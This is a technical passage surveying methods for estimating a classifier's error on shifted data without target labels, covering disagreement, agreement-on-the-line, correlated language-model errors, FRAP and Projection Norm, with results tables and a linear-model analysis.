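Here $f'$ is a second network with the same architecture, trained with a different random seed. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that on source data, the rate at which two such networks disagree is close to their error. Networks that differed only in their initial weights, trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, had an average error of 33.7% and an average disagreement of 30.7%. When the networks also had different training images, the figures were 33.6% and 34.8%. It isn't obvious why error and disagreement should be so close, since two networks that each have an error of 10% could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of inputs.

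Jiang and colleagues' explanation is a proof that expected disagreement equals expected error when the ensemble is calibrated. The ensemble is all the networks that the training procedure could produce with different seeds, and its probability for a class is the share of these networks that predict that class. It is calibrated if, among the inputs on which 80% of networks predict class 0, 80% belong to class 0, and likewise for every other share and class.

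With two classes, the proof is short. Take the inputs on which a share $q$ of the networks predict class 0. Two networks picked at random disagree on such an input with probability $2q(1-q)$. Calibration means that a share $q$ of these inputs belong to class 0, where a random network is wrong with probability $1-q$. The rest belong to class 1, where it is wrong with probability $q$. The expected error is therefore $q(1-q)+(1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$, which equals the expected disagreement. For $q=0.8$, both are 32%.

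The theorem holds for any target distribution on which the ensemble is calibrated. Suppose that, after a shift, only half of the inputs with $q=0.8$ belong to class 0. The networks still disagree on 32% of them, but the expected error is now $0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.8=50\%$. Nobody can detect this change without target labels, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the argument circular for this reason. They also show that expected disagreement is the error rate implied by the ensemble's own probabilities. Raw disagreement is therefore similar to average confidence, but uses an ensemble instead of a single network. This is an improvement, since ensembles tend to be better calibrated than their members. But when Kirsch and Gal tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the ensemble's calibration got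 worse as disagreement rose, and was worse still on CINIC-10, which adds downscaled ImageNet images of the same classes. The theorem therefore offers less assurance as shifts get harder and error estimates become more important.

In practice, disagreement is sometimes a good estimate of error on shifted data. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four kinds of image (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error in nine of the twelve combinations of training and test images. Two of the three exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches.

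### Agreement-on-the-line

Kirsch and Gal noticed that error rose almost linearly with disagreement even where the two were not equal. An estimator could use such a relationship if it could fit the line without labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way to do this in *Agreement-on-the-Line*.

They started from a result that Miller and colleagues published in 2021. On many shifts, if one plots each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy, the points fall on a nearly straight line. The plot uses the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. Fitting that line takes target labels. Baek and colleagues found that on the same shifts, agreement between pairs of neural networks also falls on a line, with nearly the same slope $a$ and intercept $b$:

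$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_T(h,h'))\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_S(h,h'))+b$$

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_T(h))\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_S(h))+b$$

$\mathrm{Agr}$ is the share of inputs on which networks $h$ and $h'$ predict the same class, $\mathrm{Acc}$ is accuracy, and the subscripts stand for source and target. Here, agreement only has to respond to the shift in the same way as accuracy. It doesn't have to equal accuracy, although it does in the theorem of Jiang and colleagues.

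The estimate takes four steps:

1. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled source data.
2. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees, once on source inputs and once on target inputs.
3. Apply the probit transform to the agreements and fit a straight line through the pairs.
4. Transform each network's source accuracy, apply the line, and transform the result back.

Suppose the fitted line has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.5, and a network has a source accuracy of 90%. The probit of 0.90 is about 1.28, so the line gives $0.8\times1.28-0.5\approx0.525$. The estimated target accuracy is $\Phi(0.525)$, or about 70%. For a network with 70% source accuracy, the same line gives an estimate of about 47%.

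Baek and colleagues call this procedure ALine-S. Their better version, ALine-D, also uses the target agreements of the particular network. For every pair, the two lines together imply

$$\tfrac12\big[\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_T(h))+\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_T(h'))\big]=\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_T(h,h'))+a\Big(\tfrac12\big[\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_S(h))+\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_S(h'))\big]-\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_S(h,h'))\Big)$$

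Only the left side of this equation is unknown. With three or more networks, there are enough pairs to solve for each network's target accuracy by least squares. Suppose two networks are both 90% accurate on the source and agree on 90% of source inputs. The line above predicts that they will agree on 70% of target inputs. If they agree on only 65%, the equation gives an average target accuracy of 65% rather than 70%.

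Baek and colleagues checked the pattern on more than 20 shifts with hundreds of networks. These are some of the MAEs in percentage points, with the $R^2$ of the agreement line:

| Target data | $R^2$ of agreement line | ALine-D | ATC | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (new images for CIFAR-10) | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (another such set) | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
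| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.996 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 0.974 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| fMoW (satellite images, later years) | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

Where the line fits well, ALine-D was only slightly more accurate than ATC on average, and ATC was better on ImageNet-V2. The difference was larger for networks with low target accuracy, where ATC's estimates were poor. ALine-D was about equally accurate for weak and strong networks. On CIFAR-10-C, its estimates also followed true accuracy about as closely as Projection Norm, the subject of the next section.

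The $R^2$ column needs no target labels, so anyone can compute it before trusting the estimate. On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, agreement and accuracy are both far from linear, and ALine-D's errors are several times larger than on most of the other sets. None of the confidence methods has a comparable check.

A good fit does not guarantee an accurate estimate, because the identifiability problem applies to agreement too. Inferring accuracy from the agreement line relies on a regularity that Baek and colleagues observed but did not prove. It did not hold for random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older kinds of model, whose agreement line had a different slope from their accuracy line.

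### When models make the same mistakes

Two models that make the same mistake agree with each other. Sorting the inputs by which of the two models is right shows how much this matters:

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 86% | 25% |
| Exactly one right | 8% | 20% |
| Both wrong, different classes | 2% | 5% |
| Both wrong, same class | 4% | 50% |
| **Disagreement** | **10%** | **25%** |
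| **Average error** | **10%** | **65%** |

In general,

$$\text{average error}-\text{disagreement}=\Pr[\text{same wrong class}]-\tfrac12\Pr[\text{exactly one right}]$$

In this invented case, the two terms on the right cancel on the source. On the target, shared mistakes grow much faster than cases where one model is right and the other is wrong, so disagreement underestimates the error by 40 points. Networks trained on the same data are prone to this because they can learn the same spurious features.

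*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* compared nine existing methods on 18 groups of target data. Raw disagreement was the worst overall, with an average mean absolute error of 14.9 points, but it was the best on natural variants of CIFAR-10, so its quality depends heavily on the task.

The agreement line can fail in the same way. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests it on foundation models, large networks that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to a task. Light adaptation leaves copies of a model very similar, so they may make similar mistakes. The researchers added a new final layer to CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and trained only that layer. The copies differed in either the layer's random initial weights, the order of the training data, or which 10% of the data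 each copy used.

Agreement was strongly linear whether the copies differed in initial weights, data order or data subset, but the agreement line matched the accuracy line only when they differed in initial weights. In the other two cases, the agreement line stayed close to the diagonal: the copies agreed almost as much on the target as on the source, while their accuracy fell. They would have passed the linearity check, but the accuracy estimates would have been far too optimistic. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ALine-D's estimates differed from the true accuracy by an average of 15% of the true value with different initial weights, 37% with different data orders and 36% with different subsets.

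The method did well on text when the models were diverse enough. OPT, GPT-2 and Llama models, pretrained on different text and fine-tuned on the same task, fell on one line. When models trained on Wikipedia answered questions about Reddit posts, ALine-D's estimate was off by 3.6% of the true score and ATC's by 19%, although ATC is designed for classification and had to be adapted. On ImageNet-V2, ATC was again better, with an error of 3.0% compared with 8.4% for ALine-D. The comparison leaves out shifts on which the $R^2$ of the agreement line was 0.95 or lower. Agreement failed to predict the accuracy of different pretrained models used without fine-tuning.

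### Language models from different companies

Models can make the same mistakes even when different companies built them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, even those with different makers and architectures. More accurate models may therefore be less useful as checks on each other.

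Two newer studies also found that different models make similar mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The three studies undermine the assumption that models from different makers make independent mistakes, but none compares a source with a shifted target, so they don't measure how much a shift would bias an estimate.

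Kim and colleagues also measured the effect on accuracy estimates by grading models against the answers of another model, the judge, which amounts to estimating accuracy by agreement. With each judge, the estimates were too high for models weaker than the judge, because shared mistakes counted as correct, and too low for stronger models, because some of their correct answers counted as wrong.

Labelled examples can correct a judge's estimate of accuracy, assuming the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates on the target as on those examples. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) examines a correction that uses these two rates. If a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and accepts 67.5% of all answers on the target, the true accuracy is $(0.675-0.40)/(0.95-0.40)=50\%$. In simulations, the correction stayed unbiased when the labelled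 examples were easier or harder overall than the target. The correction is the label-shift method of Lipton and colleagues with "right" and "wrong" as the two classes. The assumption fails if, for instance, the shift makes the judge share more of the model's mistakes.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also uses agreement in place of labels, in this case to calibrate a language model's confidence. The method's guarantee does not hold when the calibration and test data differ. Even so, when the method was applied to a different group of languages, its calibration error was 0.08, lower than the 0.14 for the model's raw token probabilities. But a variant that relied on token probabilities did worse than the raw probabilities when moved between two sets of maths problems, apparently because the relationship between token probability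 and agreement had changed.

### A foundation model as an outside opinion

If models trained on the same data share mistakes, one remedy is to use a second model trained on different data. Another is to train the second model, called a critic, to disagree with the first on the target data, as some upper bounds on error do. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* takes the first approach. Its method, FRAP, uses CLIP or a similar model, SigLIP, without fine-tuning.

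CLIP's raw probabilities are nearly uniform over the classes, even when its top choice is right. FRAP therefore first sharpens them with a temperature, chosen on the unlabelled target inputs so that CLIP's probabilities are as close as possible to the classifier's. This changes how confident CLIP is but not which class it prefers. Next, FRAP averages the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident on that input. It scores each input by how well the classifier's probabilities match this average:

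$$s(x)=\sum_j p_j(x)\,\bar p_j(x)$$

Here $p_j$ is the classifier's probability for class $j$ and $\bar p_j$ is the averaged probability. The last step is the same as in ATC, with this score in place of confidence. A confident mistake that would pass ATC's threshold can now fall below it if CLIP gives another class a higher probability.

Over the 18 groups of target data, FRAP with CLIP had an average MAE of 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for the thresholded transport method COTT and 8.5 for the better version of ATC. FRAP did best on the CIFAR sets. Its MAE was 2.1 points on natural variants of CIFAR-10, where every other method had an MAE of at least 7. It did badly on handwritten digits, with an MAE of 12.4 points compared with 2.0 for plain average confidence. When SigLIP replaced CLIP, FRAP's average MAE rose to 7.3, higher than COTT's.

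CLIP's contribution to FRAP's accuracy is uncertain. Treating CLIP's predictions as the true labels gave an MAE of 10.3, so CLIP alone estimates error poorly. But when random probabilities replaced CLIP's, FRAP still reached an MAE of 8.1, slightly better than ATC. Using CLIP's probabilities instead of random ones lowered the MAE by about 1.6 points on average. The benefit also depends on whether the outside model works well on the target domain, and the paper leaves open how to choose one without labels.

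### How many models, and how different

| Method | Models needed | Source of diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Raw disagreement | Two | Different seeds or different training data |
| Agreement-on-the-line, trained from scratch | At least three; the CIFAR-10 collection had 467 | Architectures, seeds or stages of training |
| Agreement-on-the-line, fine-tuned foundation models | At least three | Random initial weights in the final layer, or different pretrained models |
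| FRAP | The classifier and one foundation model | Different pretraining data and objective |

The method in the second row can be used without training many separate networks. Baek and colleagues applied ALine-D to copies of a single network saved at intervals during training. The MAE was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2, compared with 1.1 and 2.1 for large collections of separate networks. This approach requires either training the network or having its saved copies. For someone with one finished classifier and no others for the same task, FRAP is the only method in the table that doesn't require training another model.

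## The case for retraining on pseudo-labels: Projection Norm

Confidence methods cannot distinguish two target datasets on which a classifier gives the same outputs. The inputs contain more information than the outputs, and Projection Norm (Yu et al., 2022) extracts it by training a new network on them. The method uses the classifier's predictions on the target data as pseudo-labels and measures how far the new network's parameters end up from those of a network trained on source data. Training depends on the inputs as well as the labels, so two datasets with identical outputs can give different results.

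Projection Norm is still subject to the identifiability problem because it uses no target labels. The case for it is mainly empirical. In tests on ordinary networks, the distance between the parameters rose closely in step with the error, even on hard shifts, where confidence-based estimates of the error are often too low.

### The algorithm

The method starts from a pretrained network with parameters $\theta_0$, for example one that someone trained on ImageNet. The classifier under test, $\hat\theta$, is the result of fine-tuning this network, which means training it further on the source data. Projection Norm then takes four steps:

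1. Run the classifier on $m$ unlabelled target inputs and record the class it predicts for each.
2. Take a fresh copy of $\theta_0$ and fine-tune it on these $m$ pseudo-labelled inputs for $T$ training steps. Call the result $\tilde\theta$.
3. Take another fresh copy of $\theta_0$ and fine-tune it in the same way on $m$ labelled source examples. Call this reference model $\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$.
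4. Compute the Euclidean distance between the two sets of parameters:

$$\mathrm{ProjNorm}=\lVert\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}-\tilde\theta\rVert_2$$

The distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all parameters. ResNet18, the smallest image network in the tests, has about 11 million parameters. In the main image experiments, $m$ was 10,000 and $T$ was 1,000.

Parameter distance is normally a poor way to compare networks, because networks with very different parameters can compute the same function. Renumbering the neurons in a layer, for instance, changes the parameters but not the outputs. Parameter distance makes more sense here because both copies start from the same parameters and are trained briefly in the same way. The code that Yu and colleagues released also uses the same architecture, learning rate and random seed for both, which limits chance differences. The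 remaining distance should mostly reflect the difference between the two training sets.

Projection Norm needs more access than the confidence methods. Computing it requires the pretrained network, enough source data to train on, and the hardware for training.

### Why wrong pseudo-labels are useful

The pseudo-labels record what the classifier predicts on the target data, including its mistakes. Many of these labels are wrong on a hard shift, but that is not a problem here because the aim is not to train an accurate network.

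A classifier might distinguish cats from dogs in clear photographs but call most cats dogs in fog. The new network trains on foggy photographs in which most cats are labeled "dog", so it learns to make the same mistake. The reference model trains on correctly labeled clear photographs and learns to tell the animals apart. The networks learn different rules from different images, and both differences increase the distance between them.

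If the new network were trained on the true labels of the foggy photographs instead, it would learn to separate cats from dogs in fog, and its distance from the reference model would depend on how different foggy and clear photographs are. Neither network would have trained on the predictions of the classifier under test, so an excellent classifier and a useless one would get the same score.

Yu and colleagues offer a related explanation, which they formalize for linear models. The new network can learn only as much about the classifier as the target inputs reveal. The less the target overlaps with the source, the less the new network learns about the classifier, and the further it ends up from the reference model.

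### From a distance to an error rate

A straight line fitted to labelled shifted datasets converts the parameter distance into an estimated error rate, as it did for Deng and Zheng's Fréchet distance. If datasets with errors of 20% and 50% have distances of 1.0 and 1.6, and the others lie on the line between them, a new target with a distance of 1.3 has an estimated error of 35%.

The line is specific to the source dataset. In slides for a talk on the method, Yu and colleagues list prediction across datasets as a limitation and illustrate it with separate plots for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A line fitted to corrupted CIFAR-10 images therefore can't be used for a CIFAR-100 classifier, and someone with a new task must build and label a new collection of shifted data. Corrupting labelled source images is an easy way to do this, but the estimate then depends on real shifts following the same line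 as the corruptions.

Projection Norm is a distance, and a regression line is needed to convert it into an error estimate. This makes it harder to say whether Projection Norm corrects the optimism of the confidence methods. The distance itself is neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic, and the bias of the resulting estimate depends partly on which shifts were used to fit the line.

### The 2022 results

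Yu and colleagues compared Projection Norm with five other scores. Three are computed from the softmax outputs: average confidence, average entropy and ATC. The other two are raw disagreement and rotation prediction, which rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and measures how often a network predicts the wrong angle.

They tested image classifiers on the corrupted CIFAR sets, using two residual networks (ResNet18 and ResNet50) and an older design, VGG11. They also tested two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Both language models had been fine-tuned on a dataset called MNLI, and the targets were about a dozen sets of sentence pairs, some of which swap words or mismatch sentence lengths to mislead a model. These are the $R^2$ values for all the scores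 except rotation prediction, which does not apply to text:

| Data | Network | Average confidence | Entropy | Raw disagreement | ATC | Projection Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | ResNet18 | 0.847 | 0.872 | 0.556 | 0.860 | 0.962 |
| | ResNet50 | 0.935 | 0.946 | 0.739 | 0.949 | 0.951 |
| | VGG11 | 0.929 | 0.927 | 0.907 | 0.931 | 0.891 |
| | **Average** | **0.904** | **0.915** | **0.734** | **0.913** | **0.935** |
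| CIFAR-100-C | ResNet18 | 0.917 | 0.879 | 0.939 | 0.934 | 0.978 |
| | ResNet50 | 0.932 | 0.905 | 0.927 | 0.947 | 0.984 |
| | VGG11 | 0.899 | 0.880 | 0.919 | 0.935 | 0.953 |
| | **Average** | **0.916** | **0.888** | **0.928** | **0.939** | **0.972** |
| Language inference | BERT | 0.516 | 0.533 | 0.318 | 0.524 | 0.585 |
| | RoBERTa | 0.493 | 0.498 | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.621 |
| | **Average** | **0.505** | **0.516** | **0.409** | **0.522** | **0.603** |

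Projection Norm's clearest advantage was on CIFAR-100, where it was ahead for all three networks. Its average $R^2$ of 0.972 leaves 2.8% of the variation in true error unexplained, compared with 6.1% for ATC. If the true errors had a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical distance from the fitted line would be about 3.3 points for Projection Norm and 4.9 for ATC.

Yu and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to the datasets on which the classifier's error exceeds 40%. Projection Norm stayed close to the line on those datasets, even at errors of 90%.

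On CIFAR-10, Projection Norm's average advantage over entropy, the second-best score, comes almost entirely from ResNet18. Projection Norm practically tied with ATC on ResNet50 and did worse than ATC on VGG11.

Projection Norm's advantage is smaller when measured by rank correlation. On CIFAR-10 the average was 0.991 for Projection Norm and 0.989 for both entropy and ATC, so all three put the corrupted datasets in nearly the same order. Much of the gain in $R^2$ must therefore come from a more nearly linear relationship between score and error. Anyone with enough labelled shifted data to fit a line could fit a curve to ATC instead, and might recover part of the difference. On CIFAR-100 the gap in rank correlation was a little wider, 0.992 to 0.980.

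The language results are much weaker for every method. An $R^2$ of 0.603 means the fitted line's typical miss is still 63% as large as that from always guessing the average error. With BERT, Projection Norm also ranked the datasets less accurately than entropy did, with a rank correlation of 0.664 versus 0.734. With only about a dozen datasets, a few unusual ones can change these figures considerably.

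### Which parts of the method matter

Yu and colleagues varied the training settings and the labels to see which ones the result depends on. These are the $R^2$ values on CIFAR-10-C:

| Version of Projection Norm | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training steps (main results) | 0.962 | 0.951 | 0.891 |
| 500 steps | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.982 |
| 500 steps, with the original classifier as reference | 0.989 | 0.980 | 0.982 |
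| 500 steps, with true labels instead of pseudo-labels | 0.833 | 0.813 | 0.870 |

Pseudo-labels make the largest difference to the fit. When the new network was trained on the true labels instead, $R^2$ fell from 0.980 to 0.833 for ResNet18 and by similar or slightly smaller amounts for the other two architectures. That version doesn't involve the classifier under test, so 0.833 is roughly what a measure of the difference between the datasets achieves alone, and the rest of the fit comes from the classifier's own predictions.

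Using the original classifier as the reference model worked as well as training a new one, or slightly better, for all three networks, and it saves a training run.

For ResNet18, the number of steps and the learning rate also mattered little. Across 200 to 1,000 steps and a tenfold range of learning rates, $R^2$ stayed between 0.962 and 0.986 on CIFAR-10, and between 0.959 and 0.982 on CIFAR-100. Even the lowest of these values is higher than any other method's $R^2$ for the same network. During training, the distance for most corruptions first fell, then slowly rose and levelled off, but the order of the corruptions usually stayed the same.

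VGG11 was more sensitive to the number of steps. Halving it raised Projection Norm's $R^2$ from 0.891 to 0.982, so that it clearly outperformed ATC instead of trailing it. This suggests that the main results understate what Projection Norm can do on CIFAR-10. However, finding out which number of steps gives the better fit requires labelled shifted data.

### How many target inputs it takes

A network has to learn something general from the pseudo-labelled inputs before its parameters are informative, so Projection Norm needs a fairly large target sample. A confidence can be computed for a single input. Yu and colleagues reduced the sample for ResNet18 and cut the training steps in proportion, to a tenth of the number of inputs:

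| Target inputs | Training steps | $R^2$, CIFAR-10-C | $R^2$, CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.962 | 0.978 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0.973 | 0.972 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.977 | 0.942 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.980 | 0.942 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.946 | 0.903 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.784 | 0.466 |

They conclude that the method works reasonably well down to 1,000 or 2,000 inputs. The fall is steeper on CIFAR-100, probably because 100 inputs average only one per class. Some of the fall may also come from training for only ten steps, which gives a network little chance to learn. The experiment changed the number of inputs and the number of training steps together, so it can't separate their effects.

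When the target sample is that small, labelling it may be the better option. A hundred labelled target inputs give an unbiased estimate of the error, with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, without any assumption about the shift. Projection Norm is more useful when there are thousands of unlabelled inputs and labels are expensive.

Training also takes time. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, timed Projection Norm against their own Dispersion Score, which requires no training. The Dispersion Score groups the target inputs by pseudo-label and measures how far apart the groups lie in the network's internal features. For ResNet50 on corrupted CIFAR-10, Projection Norm took about 266 seconds for each target dataset and the Dispersion Score about 11. Over all 95 corrupted datasets, that comes to about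 seven hours for Projection Norm and 18 minutes for the Dispersion Score.

Projection Norm's extra computing time did not always produce a better fit. Averaged over three networks, its $R^2$ on corrupted CIFAR-10 was 0.947, compared with 0.972 for the Dispersion Score. On CIFAR-100, Projection Norm had the higher $R^2$, 0.985 to 0.962. Xie and colleagues also found that Projection Norm got much worse on small samples, while the Dispersion Score still did well with 50 target inputs.

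### Different misses from other methods

Two scores with the same $R^2$ can miss on the same datasets or on different ones. If they miss on different ones, combining them may help. Yu and colleagues checked this for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. For each score, they fitted a line to the true errors and recorded the residuals, which show how far each dataset's true error lies from the line. They then computed the correlation between the residuals of every pair of scores:

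| | Entropy | Average confidence | ATC | Rotation | Projection Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw disagreement | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.07 |
| Average confidence | | | 0.98 | 0.67 | −0.14 |
| ATC | | | | 0.65 | −0.19 |
| Rotation | | | | | 0.03 |

The residuals of the five older scores correlate with each other at 0.65 or higher. Those of average confidence and ATC correlate at 0.98, so averaging the two scores would gain very little. Even raw disagreement, which uses a second network, mostly errs on the same datasets as the first network's confidence. Projection Norm's residuals have a correlation of at most 0.05 with those of any other score. This is good evidence that retraining captures information that the outputs lack, at least for this network and these corruptions.

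The practical gain from combining scores was small. Yu and colleagues averaged Projection Norm with ATC, after scaling each by its standard deviation, and $R^2$ rose from 0.978 to 0.982. Some arithmetic shows why the gain was so small. Projection Norm alone leaves 2.2% of the variation unexplained and ATC leaves 6.6%. If their residuals were completely uncorrelated, a plain average would leave about

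$$\frac{2.2\%+6.6\%}{4}=2.2\%$$

which is no better than Projection Norm alone, because the benefit of averaging would only make up for ATC's larger misses. The whole improvement therefore depends on the slightly negative correlation of −0.19, which brings the figure down to about 1.8%. A correlation that small, over fewer than a hundred related datasets, could easily be chance. With weights that favoured the better score, the same figures imply an $R^2$ of about 0.986.

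A gain of 0.004 is also close to the noise in these measurements. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 500 training steps, the paper gives an $R^2$ of 0.985 in one place and 0.980 in another, although the reported settings are the same.

### What a high $R^2$ on corrupted images measures

Other researchers have reproduced the results on corrupted images. Baek and colleagues repeated the ResNet18 experiment on CIFAR-10-C and got an $R^2$ of 0.973 for Projection Norm and 0.974 for ALine-D, their agreement-based method. Xie and colleagues got similar figures. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024) reports CIFAR results for Projection Norm that match theirs to the last digit, so these results shouldn't count as another replication.

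There is less agreement about hard shifts. Xie and colleagues plotted the scores of ResNet50 on corrupted CIFAR-10 and found that Projection Norm departed from the linear trend when the error was high. *Leveraging Gradients* reports the same for one of the BREEDS datasets with corrupted images. Both papers were promoting competing scores, but Yu and colleagues were also promoting their own, Projection Norm. Their evidence that it works well at high error comes from CIFAR-100, so its advantage on hard shifts may simply depend on the dataset.

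A high $R^2$ is also fairly easy to get on the corrupted sets, because each corruption comes at five levels of severity, and both the error and almost any measure of damage rise with severity. Suppose one corruption causes errors of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% at the five levels, and another causes 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60%. The severity level alone, used as a score from 1 to 5, has an $R^2$ of 0.89 over these ten datasets, although it involves neither the images nor the classifier. The $R^2$ of 0.833 with true labels is a similar example from real data. The 0.97 is therefore best compared with the 0.8 or 0.9 that cruder scores reach, rather than with zero.

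Within those limits, a high $R^2$ shows that a single line works reasonably well for different kinds of corruption, so that blur and noise with the same error get similar scores. A measure of how different the images look would often fail at this. Xie and colleagues found two corrupted CIFAR-10 sets with almost the same Fréchet distance from the source, 223.4 and 224.0, but the same network was 61% accurate on the first and 47% on the second. They count Projection Norm among such distances too, but they demonstrate the problem only for distances between features. The ablation with true labels suggests that pseudo-labels remove much of this weakness.

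A high $R^2$ cannot show that the line holds for a new kind of shift. Yu and colleagues describe the CIFAR-100 test as one regression over 80 corrupted datasets, so they fitted and evaluated the line on the same datasets. All 80 are made from the same test images, in the same class proportions. A stricter test would fit the line without some types of corruption and test it on those, or fit it on mild shifts and test it on severe ones. The language inference targets differ in more than severity, and $R^2$ for them was only 0.603.

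The corruption tests also keep the classifier fixed and change the target. When researchers compared different classifiers, Projection Norm did much worse. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* tested language models trained to answer questions about Wikipedia articles, and correlated each method's scores with the models' accuracy on questions about other text. The correlation for Projection Norm was 0.64 on Amazon reviews and 0.79 on Reddit posts, compared with 0.98 on both for ALine-D. *Leveraging Gradients* used a separate classifier for each visual domain. Projection Norm's average $R^2$ was 0.162 on Office-31 and 0.135 on Office-Home, another collection of everyday objects, while average confidence reached 0.493 and 0.768. The Office-31 figures are imprecise because its three domains give only six pairs of source and target. But a low value for Projection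 Norm is not surprising, since fine-tuning on different source data can move the parameters by different amounts, so equal distances need not mean equal errors.

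## What a linear model shows about Projection Norm

Yu and colleagues explain Projection Norm with linear regression, where the fitted model, the retrained model and the loss all have exact formulas. The formulas show what retraining reveals that the outputs don't. They also show that the score follows the loss only under an assumption that nobody can check without target labels.

### What the training data leaves open

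A linear model multiplies each of an input's $d$ features by a parameter and adds up the results. Suppose there are $n$ training inputs, far fewer than $d$, just as a large network has more parameters than training examples. The training inputs form the rows of a matrix $X$, and their labels form a vector $y$. The $m$ target inputs form the rows of $\tilde X$, and their unknown labels form $\tilde y$. The theory assumes covariate shift without label noise, with one true model $\theta_\star$ producing every label, so that $y=X\theta_\star$ and $\tilde y=\tilde X\theta_\star$.

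With fewer examples than parameters, many models fit the training labels perfectly. The theory uses the one whose parameter vector is shortest, the minimum-norm interpolator. *Task Shift* (2025), a study of similar linear models, notes that gradient descent on the squared loss leads to this solution. If training starts from zero, each step adds a weighted sum of training inputs to the parameters, so the parameters never leave the span of those inputs (the set of all their weighted sums). The fitted model is therefore

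$$\hat\theta=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}X\theta_\star=P\theta_\star$$

where $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the span of the training inputs. It keeps the part of a vector that lies in the span and discards the part at right angles to it.

In an example with three features, the training inputs are $(2,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ and the true model is $(1,1,1)$, so the training labels are 2 and 1. The fitted model is $(1,1,0)$. Its third parameter is zero because the third feature is zero in every training input.

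The test loss, the mean squared error on the target, comes entirely from the discarded part of the true model:

$$\mathrm{TestLoss}=\frac1m\lVert\tilde X\hat\theta-\tilde y\rVert_2^2=\frac1m\lVert\tilde X(I-P)\theta_\star\rVert_2^2$$

In the example, let the target inputs be $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,s)$, with $s$ between 0 and 1. The fitted model predicts the first input's label correctly. It predicts 0 for the second, whose true label is $s$, so the loss is $s^2/2$.

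The model's outputs on these two inputs are 1 and 0. If the true model were $(1,1,3)$, the training labels, the fitted model and its outputs would all be the same, but the loss would be nine times larger. No score computed from the outputs, such as average confidence, can distinguish the two cases.

### Why retraining is a projection

The linear version of Projection Norm uses the fitted model's numerical outputs on the target as pseudo-labels. A new model starts from zero and learns to reproduce them by minimizing

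$$\sum_{j=1}^m\big(\tilde x_j^\top\theta-\tilde x_j^\top\hat\theta\big)^2$$

Each training step now adds a weighted sum of target inputs, so the new model stays in the span of the target inputs. The only model in that span that reproduces all the pseudo-labels is $\tilde P\hat\theta$, where $\tilde P$ is the projection onto the span. The score is the distance between the fitted model and the retrained one:

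$$\mathrm{ProjNormLinear}=\lVert\hat\theta-\tilde P\hat\theta\rVert_2$$

In the example, the target inputs span axes 1 and 3. Retraining turns $(1,1,0)$ into $(1,0,0)$, which gives a score of 1.

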